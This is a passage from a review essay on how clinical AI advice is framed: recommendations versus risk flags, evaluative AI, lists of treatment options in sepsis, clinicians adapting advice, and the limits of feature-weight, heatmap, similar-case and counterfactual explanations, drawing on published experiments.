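Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, scored decisions as right or wrong. They designed a display for teams that must quickly decide whether a severely injured child needs a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical intervention. They first asked 19 physicians what the display should show. Seventeen wanted recommended interventions, and 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive an intervention. In a later interview, a physician said that the label "medium risk" would leave them asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

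Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers from six health systems then took part in an online experiment. They watched 12 narrated videos of simulated patients, which the researchers had created from real cases where the need for one of the two treatments was hard to judge. The narration lasted about 90 seconds on average, and participants had 30 seconds more to finish answering. Each participant saw three kinds of display:

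- For three patients, there was no AI support.
- For three patients, a synthesis collected the findings as the narrator reported them and highlighted abnormal or changing values.
- For six patients, the same synthesis appeared, followed at the end by a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment.

The researchers assigned each participant 12 recommendations, nine right and three wrong. They excluded one participant's decisions because of technical problems, which left 816 decisions by 34 people.

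The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the synthesis and recommendation as with no support (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the synthesis alone, the odds ratio was 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98), too uncertain to show a benefit. The difference between the two displays was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96 to 2.14). The experiment therefore shows that the fuller display was better than no support, but not that the recommendation caused the improvement. The risk prediction, which appeared at the same time, might also have helped.

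The recommendations appeared last, often after participants had chosen an answer. In 134 of the 408 decisions in this condition, participants had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared. In another 194, they kept an answer they had chosen before seeing it. Only 52 final answers (13%) were chosen after the recommendation appeared and matched it, so few decisions could have resulted from following it.

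Participants also seem to have done better in this condition before they saw any recommendation. Of the final answers they chose during the narration, 64% were right, compared with 55% with the synthesis alone, even though the displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap arises because the 64% leaves out 16 early wrong answers that participants later corrected, but including them lowers the figure only to about 61%. The remaining difference may be due to chance or to the particular cases, so the odds ratio of 1.80 could overstate how much the recommendations helped.

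Still, a few participants used the recommendations to correct mistakes. They switched to the right answer in 15 of the 66 decisions where they had already chosen a wrong answer and then saw a right recommendation. They abandoned a right answer in only 2 of the 31 decisions where they then saw a wrong recommendation. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a late recommendation can work as a check on an earlier decision. Some tools require a first judgement before showing advice, whereas participants here could answer whenever they liked.

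Participants disagreed about how useful the recommendations were. Eighteen said they had considered them, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation because "it forces me to stop and think", while a surgeon found disagreement with the AI "discomfiting". Some of those who ignored the recommendations found them lacking in nuance or wanted to know how the system had been trained. Others worried that rejecting a recommendation could damage trust within the team or have legal consequences.

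The clinicians had fewer concerns about the synthesis, which one resident called "pretty objective". But a synthesis can also mislead by highlighting an unimportant finding or omitting information that the team has not yet collected. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing clinicians what is missing as well as what is known.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The experiments compared different things, so their results are compatible.

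| | Crisis-line experiment | Trauma experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Display without a recommendation | A flag giving the model's judgement of risk | Organised patient data with no judgement of risk |
| Display with a recommendation | The model's output as an instruction | The same data, then a risk prediction and a recommendation |
| Quality of the advice | From an unbiased or a deliberately biased model | Right 75% of the time |
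| Main outcome | Unequal treatment of callers | Correct treatment decisions |

Together, these studies suggest that naming an action makes advice more influential, which helps when the advice is good and does harm when it is systematically bad. Most of the support comes from the crisis-line experiment, because the trauma teams had often decided before the recommendation appeared. In a later sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, decisions were also better with a recommended treatment than with a list of options to avoid.

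Neither experiment shows that a flag leads to more correct decisions than a recommendation. Adam and colleagues did not score accuracy, and Mastrianni and colleagues did not test a risk prediction on its own. A fair test would present the same model output in both forms on the same clinical cases, include a visible message for low-risk patients, and measure how often clinicians follow correct and incorrect advice in each form.

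### Evidence for and against the clinician's own hypotheses

Some researchers want decision-support tools to help clinicians test their own ideas instead of recommending answers. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this evaluative AI and illustrates it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies the advice, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

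According to Miller, experts make decisions by using intuition to find a few plausible options and then looking for evidence about each one. In a study Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The most successful trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with a one-sided explanation gives little help in finding such evidence, because the explanation supports the tool's answer.

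Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and lets the doctor choose which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change in colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working prototype that displays evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

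Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate such evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding x, it is

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)],

the logarithm of how much more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive value supports the hypothesis and a negative value counts against it. As an invented example, suppose bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of other lesions. Bleeding then multiplies the odds of this cancer by three, so a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) rises to 43% (odds of 3 to 4). If itching occurs in 10% of these cancers and 30% of other lesions, it divides the odds by three and brings the probability back to 20%. This simple combination assumes that the two findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. A tool that displayed only the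 final 20% would hide two strong pieces of evidence that cancel out.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* makes a related criticism of tools that offer advice for clinicians to accept or reject. Experts often report that such tools flag patients they already know about, which adds work in easy cases and gives little help in hard ones. In its study, 25 physicians thought aloud while using eight kinds of AI information on complex sepsis cases. The information influenced them in several ways, such as helping them resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. Counting accepted and rejected advice would miss these effects, though thinking aloud cannot show whether the physicians' decisions improved.

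### Tests of evaluative AI

The main controlled experiments on evaluative AI have used lay people. Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and the third saw only the evidence for and against all three prices. The model was wrong about half of the houses. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with its predictions, including those they could not see.

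| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 |

Showing people evidence on all the options made them more selective. Their agreement with wrong predictions fell about three times as much as their agreement with right ones, compared with the group that saw the prediction. They also scored better on a measure that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones.

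However, the model's 50% accuracy favoured any design that made people more sceptical. According to the accuracy formula, the same changes would help only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time. If it were right 80% of the time, people's accuracy would fall by about one percentage point. Even this estimate is generous to the design, because people who rejected a wrong prediction could still choose the wrong one of the two remaining prices.

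Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price when the true price was high, and every participant chose medium. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". Hiding the model's conclusion did not remove the model's error, because the model also produced the evidence.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no improvement. The study asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four individuals had an above-median income. The evaluative group could click to see evidence for and against, but only 63% opened both sides every time. Of the five groups, the evaluative group made the least accurate estimates and the group that saw only a recommendation made the most accurate, though the differences were not significant. The model was about as accurate as the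 participants, so any design could have helped only a little.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to decide whether a theme was present in word puzzles. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence than people with no AI to say that a theme was present. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people with no AI in how much evidence they needed. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias because it changes which errors people make without changing how many.

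Whether that shift is harmful depends on the decision. A lower threshold means fewer missed cases and more false alarms, which might be worthwhile for a condition as dangerous as sepsis. The participants also started out very reluctant to say a theme was present, so recommendations moved them closer to a neutral threshold.

Research with clinicians is more limited. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed the development of a Norwegian system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The developers had struggled to explain the model to clinicians' satisfaction. Clinicians came to trust it when a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. But the study involved three clinicians and nine infants, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, so it provides evidence about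 their trust in the system but not their reliance on it.

The theory is also still developing. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several models could debate the competing hypotheses, but this is a research agenda and not a tested tool.

### The cost in time

Evaluative AI requires more work from clinicians than a recommendation does, and Miller acknowledges that it is unlikely to reduce mental effort. Miller recommends it for infrequent, important decisions when people have time to explore the options.

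The experiments found different effects of evaluative AI on decision time. Le and colleagues found no difference from recommendations. In the income study by Kornowicz, people took about 52 seconds per decision with evaluative AI and 41 with only a recommendation. Benk and Miller found a larger gap, 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9. With that gap, a clinician who made 30 such decisions in a shift would spend almost ten extra minutes on them.

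This delay would matter most in emergencies, but some of it comes from making people request and compare evidence. The trauma synthesis instead filled in automatically as the narrator spoke, and Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in decision time between their three conditions. Unlike evaluative AI, however, their synthesis organised the findings without weighing them for or against a treatment. An early mock-up had separated the evidence for a treatment from the evidence against it, but several physicians preferred layouts that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time.

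## One recommendation, several options or options to avoid

A tool can recommend a single treatment, list several reasonable ones, or list only the treatments to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues compared these displays in late 2025 with physicians who treat sepsis. Physicians who saw a single recommendation made the most good decisions, even though most of the recommendations were poor. This is surprising because the other two displays leave more of the decision to the clinician, which ought to be safer when the model is often wrong.

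### Six hard cases and three kinds of advice

The experiment used the model that estimates a patient's risk of death under twelve treatment plans. The researchers first checked its advice against the records of 6,928 past patients, using a score that combines survival with changes in severity of illness. Overall, the model's choices scored significantly better than those of the treating clinicians. Its advantage shrank significantly for patients with many abnormal measurements and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. In both groups it scored lower than the clinicians, though not significantly. Doctors are most likely to want help with patients like these, so the researchers chose six complex cases for the experiment.

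The 228 participants were critical care physicians in the United States, nearly all with more than five years' experience in intensive care. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three formats:

- **Recommended Treatment** showed the plan with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- **Options to Consider** showed two or three plans with lower estimated risks than the others.
- **Options to Avoid** showed the one to three plans with the highest estimated risks.

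Each physician decided on four cases and could then choose to do the other two. One case, chosen at random, came without advice, which gave the researchers 225 unaided decisions for comparison.

The Recommended Treatment screen named only one plan. It introduced this as "a treatment plan you may want to consider", which is worded as a suggestion, but went on to call it a recommendation. The experiment therefore compared one plan with several, and advice for a plan with advice against it, but did not compare firm verbs with soft ones.

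### The treatment grid and the expert ratings

Physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from a grid that combined four fluid options (diuretics, no fluid, up to one litre, or more than one litre) with three vasopressor options (none, one, or several). Each case also had two to four conditional plans, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond, which brought the total to 14 to 16 choices.

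The grid lets researchers measure how close a decision is to the advice. They called a plan adjacent if it matched the advised plan on one axis of the grid and was one step away on the other. In the invented example below, the model recommends up to one litre of fluid and one vasopressor.

| | Diuretics | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No vasopressor** | Other | Other | Adjacent | Other |
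| **One vasopressor** | Other | Adjacent | Recommended | Adjacent |
| **Several vasopressors** | Other | Other | Adjacent | Other |

Five sepsis experts, who did not see the model's output, rated every choice from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). Their ratings for 28 of the 88 choices were more than three points apart, so they discussed those choices and agreed on a score for each. Each of the other choices received its median rating. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score for its case, and each case had one to four optimal choices.

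"Optimal" here means the panel's preferred treatment, which may not be the one that would have saved the patient. In at least one case the best score was only 5. Practising physicians also disagreed, choosing an average of 7.7 different plans per case when they had no advice.

### Which differences were significant

The table shows how often physicians made an optimal choice and how often they would have if they had always followed the advice. The last column compares each format with unaided decisions.

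| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed | Odds ratio against no advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10–2.58), p = 0.077 |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72–1.63), p = 0.98 |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54–1.22), p = 0.74 |

Physicians who saw a recommendation did significantly better than those who saw Options to Avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002), but not those who saw Options to Consider (1.56, p = 0.14). No format differed significantly from unaided decisions. In the table, the confidence interval for the recommendation excludes 1 although its p-value is above 0.05. The p-values include a correction for multiple comparisons, but the intervals apparently do not.

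The one significant contrast is also less certain than it looks. The researchers had planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings, but switched to optimal choices because these are easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, the recommendation still did better than Options to Avoid, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

The recommendation did better in another analysis, which also accepted plans that scored at least 6 and adjusted for how good each format's advice was. In that analysis, it did significantly better than no advice (odds ratio 2.26, 1.36 to 3.74) and than both lists. The adjustment matters because the recommended plan was optimal in only about two of the six cases, whereas each of the other formats gave good advice in three. Still, this was one of several alternative analyses, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

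The gap in quality between the advice and the physicians' decisions is much larger than any of these differences. Physicians who always followed the recommendation would have made an optimal choice 31.8% of the time, but those who saw it chose optimally 56.3% of the time, so they must have rejected or changed a great deal of poor advice.

### Advice adaptation

Unaided physicians chose the plan the model would have recommended in 8.0% of decisions, while physicians who saw the recommendation chose it in 26.8%. A study that recorded only acceptance and rejection would have treated the other 73% of decisions as rejections that the advice had not influenced.

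Sivaraman and colleagues separated cases with good recommendations from those with poor ones and counted how often physicians chose an adjacent plan.

| Quality of the recommendation | Adjacent plan, no advice | Adjacent plan, with recommendation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% | 0.003 |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% | 0.09 |

Fewer physicians chose a plan close to but different from the recommended one when the recommendation was good, and more did when it was poor. The researchers call the pattern with poor recommendations advice adaptation, in which physicians reconsider the case when they see advice they disagree with, then move towards it without accepting all of it. They often accepted the recommended fluid plan but changed the vasopressors. In the case of a woman with sepsis from a kidney infection, the share of physicians who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluid failed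 was 24 percentage points higher with the recommendation than without it.

The difference between the two rows of the table is highly significant, but not all of it supports adaptation. Much of the fall in the first row could come from physicians accepting a good recommendation instead of choosing a plan next to it. The direct evidence for adaptation is the rise in the second row, which is not significant on its own. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result.

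Adaptation helped because plans adjacent to the poor recommendations were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away (odds ratio 48.4, with a wide interval of 13.6 to 172.6). A physician who moved one step off the recommended plan therefore had a good chance of reaching the best one. If the best plan had been in the opposite corner of the grid, a partial move towards the advice would have made decisions worse.

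Physicians also moved towards poor recommendations. They became more likely to choose exactly the recommended plan, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so some of it was over-reliance. Any skill they showed in telling good advice from poor was in how they modified the advice, which a measure based on acceptance alone would have missed.

The two lists produced less adaptation. Physicians who saw Options to Consider chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. The increase was 27 percentage points when the list was good and 16 when it was poor, but the difference between these increases was not significant. Choices adjacent to a listed plan did not increase in either situation.

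Options to Avoid had little chance to help because most of these physicians were unlikely to make the mistakes it warned against. When the warnings were good, physicians chose a listed plan 5.2% of the time without the warning and 5.0% with it. When the list wrongly included a good plan, the share who chose a listed plan fell from 15.5% without the warning to 4.1% with it. Twenty-three physicians commented that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

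### Earlier evidence of partial acceptance

The idea of adaptation came from watching clinicians at work. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients, whose cases came from real records. The clinicians had no AI advice for the first patient. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician, an earlier model that chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

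The researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice:

| Group | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without any influence from the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts of the advice and rejected, changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either accepted a recommendation or dismissed it entirely |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

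Only the three clinicians in the Consider group behaved as most studies of reliance assume. Clinicians who negotiated might accept a vasopressor but add fluid, or agree with a treatment but change the dose. One planned to start with fluid and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond, the kind of conditional plan that the later experiment offered as a choice. The advice still had no influence on half of this group's 36 decisions.

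Some of the negotiation was a response to the model's defects. The fluid doses it recommended were so small that one clinician compared them to "sprinkling water on her". The researchers had also picked moments when its recommendations differed from common practice, which probably led more clinicians to ignore it.

The AI advice may have influenced clinicians' choices indirectly. Clinicians agreed with the majority of senior physicians in 63% of decisions without AI and 50% with it, though the drop was not statistically significant. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from the majority, only six fully matched the recommendation. This fits the idea that advice can move clinicians away from their usual choice without leading them to fully adopt the recommended one. The study could not show whether negotiation was good for patients because it had no standard for a correct decision,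 which the later experiment added.

An intensive care simulation gives more direct evidence that physicians revise their plans. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their prescription. They changed it in 105 of 228 trials (46%). The treatment-grid experiment recorded only final choices, so its evidence for adaptation comes from comparing different physicians.

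*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* sorted individual thoughts instead of clinicians. It defines a reasoning cue as any single piece of AI information that can affect a decision, such as a risk score, an unusual feature of the case, or the name of a treatment. From the think-aloud sessions, the researchers identified eleven ways cues influenced physicians. One was adaptation, which they linked to the earlier Negotiate group. It often occurred when the AI proposed more aggressive treatment than the physician would normally give. For example, several physicians who saw advice to add a second vasopressor preferred to see first how the patient responded to fluid.

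Merely mentioning a treatment also made physicians more likely to consider it. For one patient who had received a lot of fluid, every AI display mentioned diuretics in some form. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered starting diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered diuretics. This is a single case with few physicians, but it is a reason to be careful about which treatments a list includes. Physicians also complained about options they found irrelevant, and one asked, "why do I even have to look at C and D?"

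The reasoning-cue study and the treatment-grid experiment are not independent evidence, because they used the same model and all four of the study's patients reappeared among the experiment's six. Adaptation may be less common with another model, or in a condition where treatment cannot be divided into doses and steps.

### When a longer list changes more decisions

Options to Consider had no measurable effect on the sepsis physicians, but lists of options can have large effects. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) gave 402 American physicians two written cases in which they could keep the current plan or choose an alternative. One group saw a single alternative and the other saw two or more. Physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when offered one and in 62.1% when offered several (adjusted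 odds ratio 1.90, 1.09 to 3.30).

The effect was larger for a patient with back pain who had asked for more of an opioid painkiller. An alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. When the alert listed one drug, 30.5% of physicians switched, compared with 56.4% when it listed two, three or four. In the other case, a patient with hip pain was due to see a surgeon, and the alternative was to also try another anti-inflammatory drug. The share of physicians who chose this alternative rose from 57.5% to 67.8%.

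In a well-known 1995 experiment, Redelmeier and Shafir found that offering physicians a second drug made them less likely to choose either one, and the share who chose an alternative fell from 47% to 28%. They argued that a harder choice drives people back to the existing plan. Altinger and colleagues found the opposite using an updated version of the same hip case.

Physicians who picked at random would also choose an alternative more often from a longer list, because it contains more of them. If the list held the current plan and one alternative, they would choose the alternative 50% of the time. The share choosing any alternative would rise to 67% with two alternatives, 75% with three and 80% with four. In the back pain case, the observed shares for two, three and four alternatives were 55%, 59% and 55%. Random choice would have produced a steady rise, so it does not explain the result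 well.

The comparison with the sepsis experiment is limited because the tasks differed. In this trial, every listed drug was sound, all had similar risks and benefits, and keeping the current plan was also reasonable. The researchers told physicians that there was no single right answer. The trial therefore measured how willing physicians were to change the current plan, but it could not test whether they could reject wrong advice because it gave them none.

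The lists also differed in how much their options agreed. The anti-inflammatory drugs were all alternatives to the opioid, and Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped them together and read the list as an implicit recommendation. The sepsis lists could contain conflicting plans, and one physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Adding options may strengthen advice when the options agree and weaken it when they don't, but neither experiment deliberately varied agreement.

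Research outside medicine suggests that the length of a list can be useful information. Conformal prediction builds lists designed to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, so the list grows when the model is uncertain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 paid participants worked on three non-clinical tasks. Fixed-length lists mostly improved accuracy compared with a control group, and conformal lists improved it further, although both kinds contained the right answer equally often.

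The sepsis lists always had two or three plans and no such guarantee, so physicians could learn little from a list's length about how far to trust it. Even with conformal lists, it is unclear how best to use them. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), researchers still lack a clear account of how these lists affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. Lists of possible diagnoses written by language models, which do not draw on a fixed set of answers, are even harder to compare.

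### Why softer framing helped on the crisis line but not in intensive care

In the crisis-line study, clinicians treated callers unequally when a biased model recommended an action, but there was no detectable inequality when it only flagged a risk. The sepsis physicians did not measurably benefit from either of the less directive formats. No experiment has directly tested why the results differ, but plausible reasons include the task, the number of possible answers, the quality of the advice, and mental effort.

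The difference in tasks is the simplest way to reconcile these findings. In both experiments, clinicians who saw the softer displays performed about as well as clinicians without advice. That was a good result on the crisis line, where success meant equal treatment and unaided clinicians showed no detectable bias. It was a mediocre result for the complex sepsis cases, where unaided physicians made an optimal choice less than half the time. If a display leaves clinicians' performance unchanged, it protects them from a harmful model, but they also miss the benefit of a helpful one.

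This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same displays to clinicians with different levels of skill. It also fits Options to Avoid better than Options to Consider, which changed what physicians chose without improving their choices overall. The softer displays also differed in content, since the crisis-line flag left out the action while both sepsis lists named treatments. It is unknown how physicians would have responded to a plain flag for a high risk of death in these six cases.

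Rejecting a wrong recommendation helps a clinician more when there are fewer possible answers. On the crisis line there were only two answers, so a clinician who rejected the wrong one automatically gave the right one. A sepsis physician who rejected a poor plan still had to find a good one among more than a dozen others.

This lowers the break-even point in the accuracy formula. If physicians who reject poor advice find an optimal plan 47% of the time, as the unaided physicians did, following good and bad advice less often improves accuracy only when less than about 32% of the advice is right, instead of less than half. The sepsis recommendations were optimal about that often, so general scepticism would have barely changed accuracy. The calculation is approximate because physicians who rejected an optimal plan could sometimes choose another optimal one.

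A larger set of answers also lets clinicians adapt a recommendation. Clinicians on the crisis line had to accept or reject the advice, because there is no middle option between sending the police and sending medical help. In the sepsis grid, they could keep the sound half of a poor plan. This is the most specific explanation for why recommendations did so little harm in the sepsis experiment and clear harm in the crisis-line experiment, but it is untested. No study has changed the number of answers while keeping the cases and the advice the same.

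The two models differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as in how good their advice was. The crisis-line model repeatedly made the same error against the same groups of people, while the sepsis model's errors varied from case to case and its poor plans were usually close to good ones. Adam and colleagues argue that flags left clinicians free enough to correct for the model's mistakes. In sepsis, physicians were also able to do this when given a recommendation, perhaps because most considered themselves experts in the condition and the errors were easy to repair.

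Researchers have tested this explanation only in part. Sivaraman and colleagues compared good and poor advice, but the cases with good advice may have differed from the others in many other ways. Their experiment also did not include a recommendation that was badly wrong. Such a recommendation might do as much damage in intensive care as the biased ones did on the crisis line, in which case softer framing might be safer.

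Sivaraman and colleagues favour mental effort as an explanation. They propose that a single plan is quick to read, so physicians can think about the patient, whereas a list makes them work out what the AI means. Some of the physicians' comments support this. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen the recommendation. One said it felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". All eight who complained of extra burden had seen one of the lists. Physicians who saw the recommendation were also more likely to report that it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own.

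The measurements are less supportive. Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the three formats. In the 2023 study, clinicians rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw a chart of five alternative treatments than when they had no AI. But the case without AI always came first and the chart always came last, so tiredness could have contributed. A non-clinical experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that adding recommendations to a vehicle-selection task made people faster and more accurate without changing their reported workload, so recommendations can evidently help for reasons other than reduced effort.

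Effort therefore remains a hypothesis, because Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure it directly and report one median decision time, 106 seconds per case, for all the formats together. Separate times for each format would help, but they would be hard to interpret without some record of what physicians were thinking. A longer time could mean that a physician was puzzling over the list, or that the advice had prompted a second look at the patient.

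## Explanations that show features, image regions or similar cases

Designers can add an explanation of why the model produced its output, whether the tool recommends one treatment, lists several or only reports a risk. These explanations have had mixed effects on clinicians' performance, although many developers and regulators expect them to make advice safer. In the 13 studies that measured this effect in the review by Jackson and colleagues, performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

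The word "explanation" also covers very different displays. The review counted anything researchers intended to explain, support or clarify the AI's output, so a box around a broken rib and a list of blood results would both qualify.

### Four kinds of explanation

Leaving aside text written by language models, there are four common kinds.

**Feature weights** show how much each fact about the patient raised or lowered the model's output. For example, a model might estimate that a patient with sepsis has a 31% risk of death. The display might start from an average risk of 18%, add 8 percentage points for low blood pressure, 6 for high blood lactate and 3 for age, and subtract 4 for healthy kidneys. If the model works by adding up such terms, the list shows its actual calculation. For more complex models, developers estimate the weights afterwards. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly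 altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula only approximates how the model behaves for very similar patients.

**Heatmaps** colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. According to *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), the most common explanation in medical imaging is a saliency map. It shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

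**Similar-case explanations** compare the patient with examples from the model's training data. Nicolson and colleagues built a model that estimates gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. It compares parts of the new image with 65 stored parts of earlier images and weights the similarities. These comparisons also serve as the explanation, but 65 are too many for a clinician to take in, so the researchers removed the smallest weights. The four comparisons shown on the screen then accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning, up from 42%, so the explanation still left out a fifth of the calculation it came from.

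**Counterfactuals** describe a change to the input that would change the output, such as "with a normal lactate level, the estimated risk would be 25%". For an image, a second model can generate an altered version, such as the same X-ray without a suspicious shadow. Nicolson and colleagues warn that such images may not be clinically plausible. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than two other methods. These ratings do not show whether clinicians would make better decisions.

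| Explanation | What a clinician can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Which facts raised or lowered the output | Whether those facts deserve that weight |
| Heatmap | Which parts of the image affected the output | Whether the model interpreted them correctly |
| Similar cases | Which earlier cases the model treats as alike | Whether the resemblance matters medically |
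| Counterfactual | What change would alter the output | Whether making that change would help the patient |

All four describe the model, not the disease. A lower lactate level would reduce the model's estimate, but a drug that lowers lactate would not necessarily save the patient.

### Why a heatmap cannot confirm a diagnosis

If a tool reports pneumonia and its heatmap highlights the lower right lung, the clinician learns that this region affected the output. But the highlight could look the same if the model had mistaken an old scar for an infection.

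A simple model makes the problem clear. Let the probability of pneumonia be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x is the brightness of a pixel, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A small change in pixel i changes p at the rate p(1 − p)wᵢ, which is what a saliency map displays. Now take two models with the same weights but different constants, so that one gives this patient a 90% probability of pneumonia and the other gives 10%. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, the two heatmaps are identical, although the models reach opposite conclusions. Real image models are far more complicated, but their saliency maps also measure sensitivity and not correctness.

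A heatmap can still reveal some errors. If it highlights a region unrelated to the diagnosis, the clinician has a reason to doubt the advice. But a highlight in a sensible place is weak evidence that the advice is right. Nicolson and colleagues also cite research showing that many saliency methods produce maps that do not depend on the model. Even a sensible map from such a method reveals little about the model.

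### Exposing errors or giving reassurance

The main argument for explanations is that they help clinicians decide when to trust a tool. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory that people can use the reasons for advice to "debug" it. For example, a tool might show that it recommended more fluid mainly because of a low blood pressure reading, and a doctor who knows that the cuff had slipped could then reject the advice.

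A rival account is that people treat the presence of any explanation as a sign that the tool is competent. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) discusses a non-clinical experiment in which explanations increased the influence of advice, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. The experimenters suggested that participants found the explanation reassuring without assessing its quality.

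If explanations expose errors, clinicians should follow wrong advice less often and right advice at least as often. If explanations only reassure, clinicians should follow both more often. By the accuracy formula, an equal rise in both rates still improves accuracy if the tool is right more than half the time, even though clinicians are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Researchers therefore have to report results for right and wrong advice separately to distinguish the two accounts.

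The content of an explanation may also reassure clinicians. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from reasoning that matches the user's expectations, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of good performance. The Danish clinicians they interviewed liked seeing the features for and against each prediction because this resembled their own reasoning. But familiar reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer, especially when the clinician would have made the same mistake.

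### Annotations and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Marking the abnormality on an X-ray can help when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 follow-up to their earlier experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians correct advice, with or without an annotation showing where the condition was visible. Annotations raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12).

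The researchers again labelled the advice as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. In their statistical model, an annotation multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the label was human, which works out at about 1.3 when the label was AI. The difference was not significant, but it leaves the benefit of annotating AI advice uncertain. Because all the advice was right, the experiment cannot show whether annotations also make wrong advice more convincing.

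In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each reviewed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the important regions of the X-ray, a local explanation, which concerns the individual case. The other group saw the patient's X-ray compared with a typical example of the proposed diagnosis. The researchers called this a global explanation, which describes how the model works in general.

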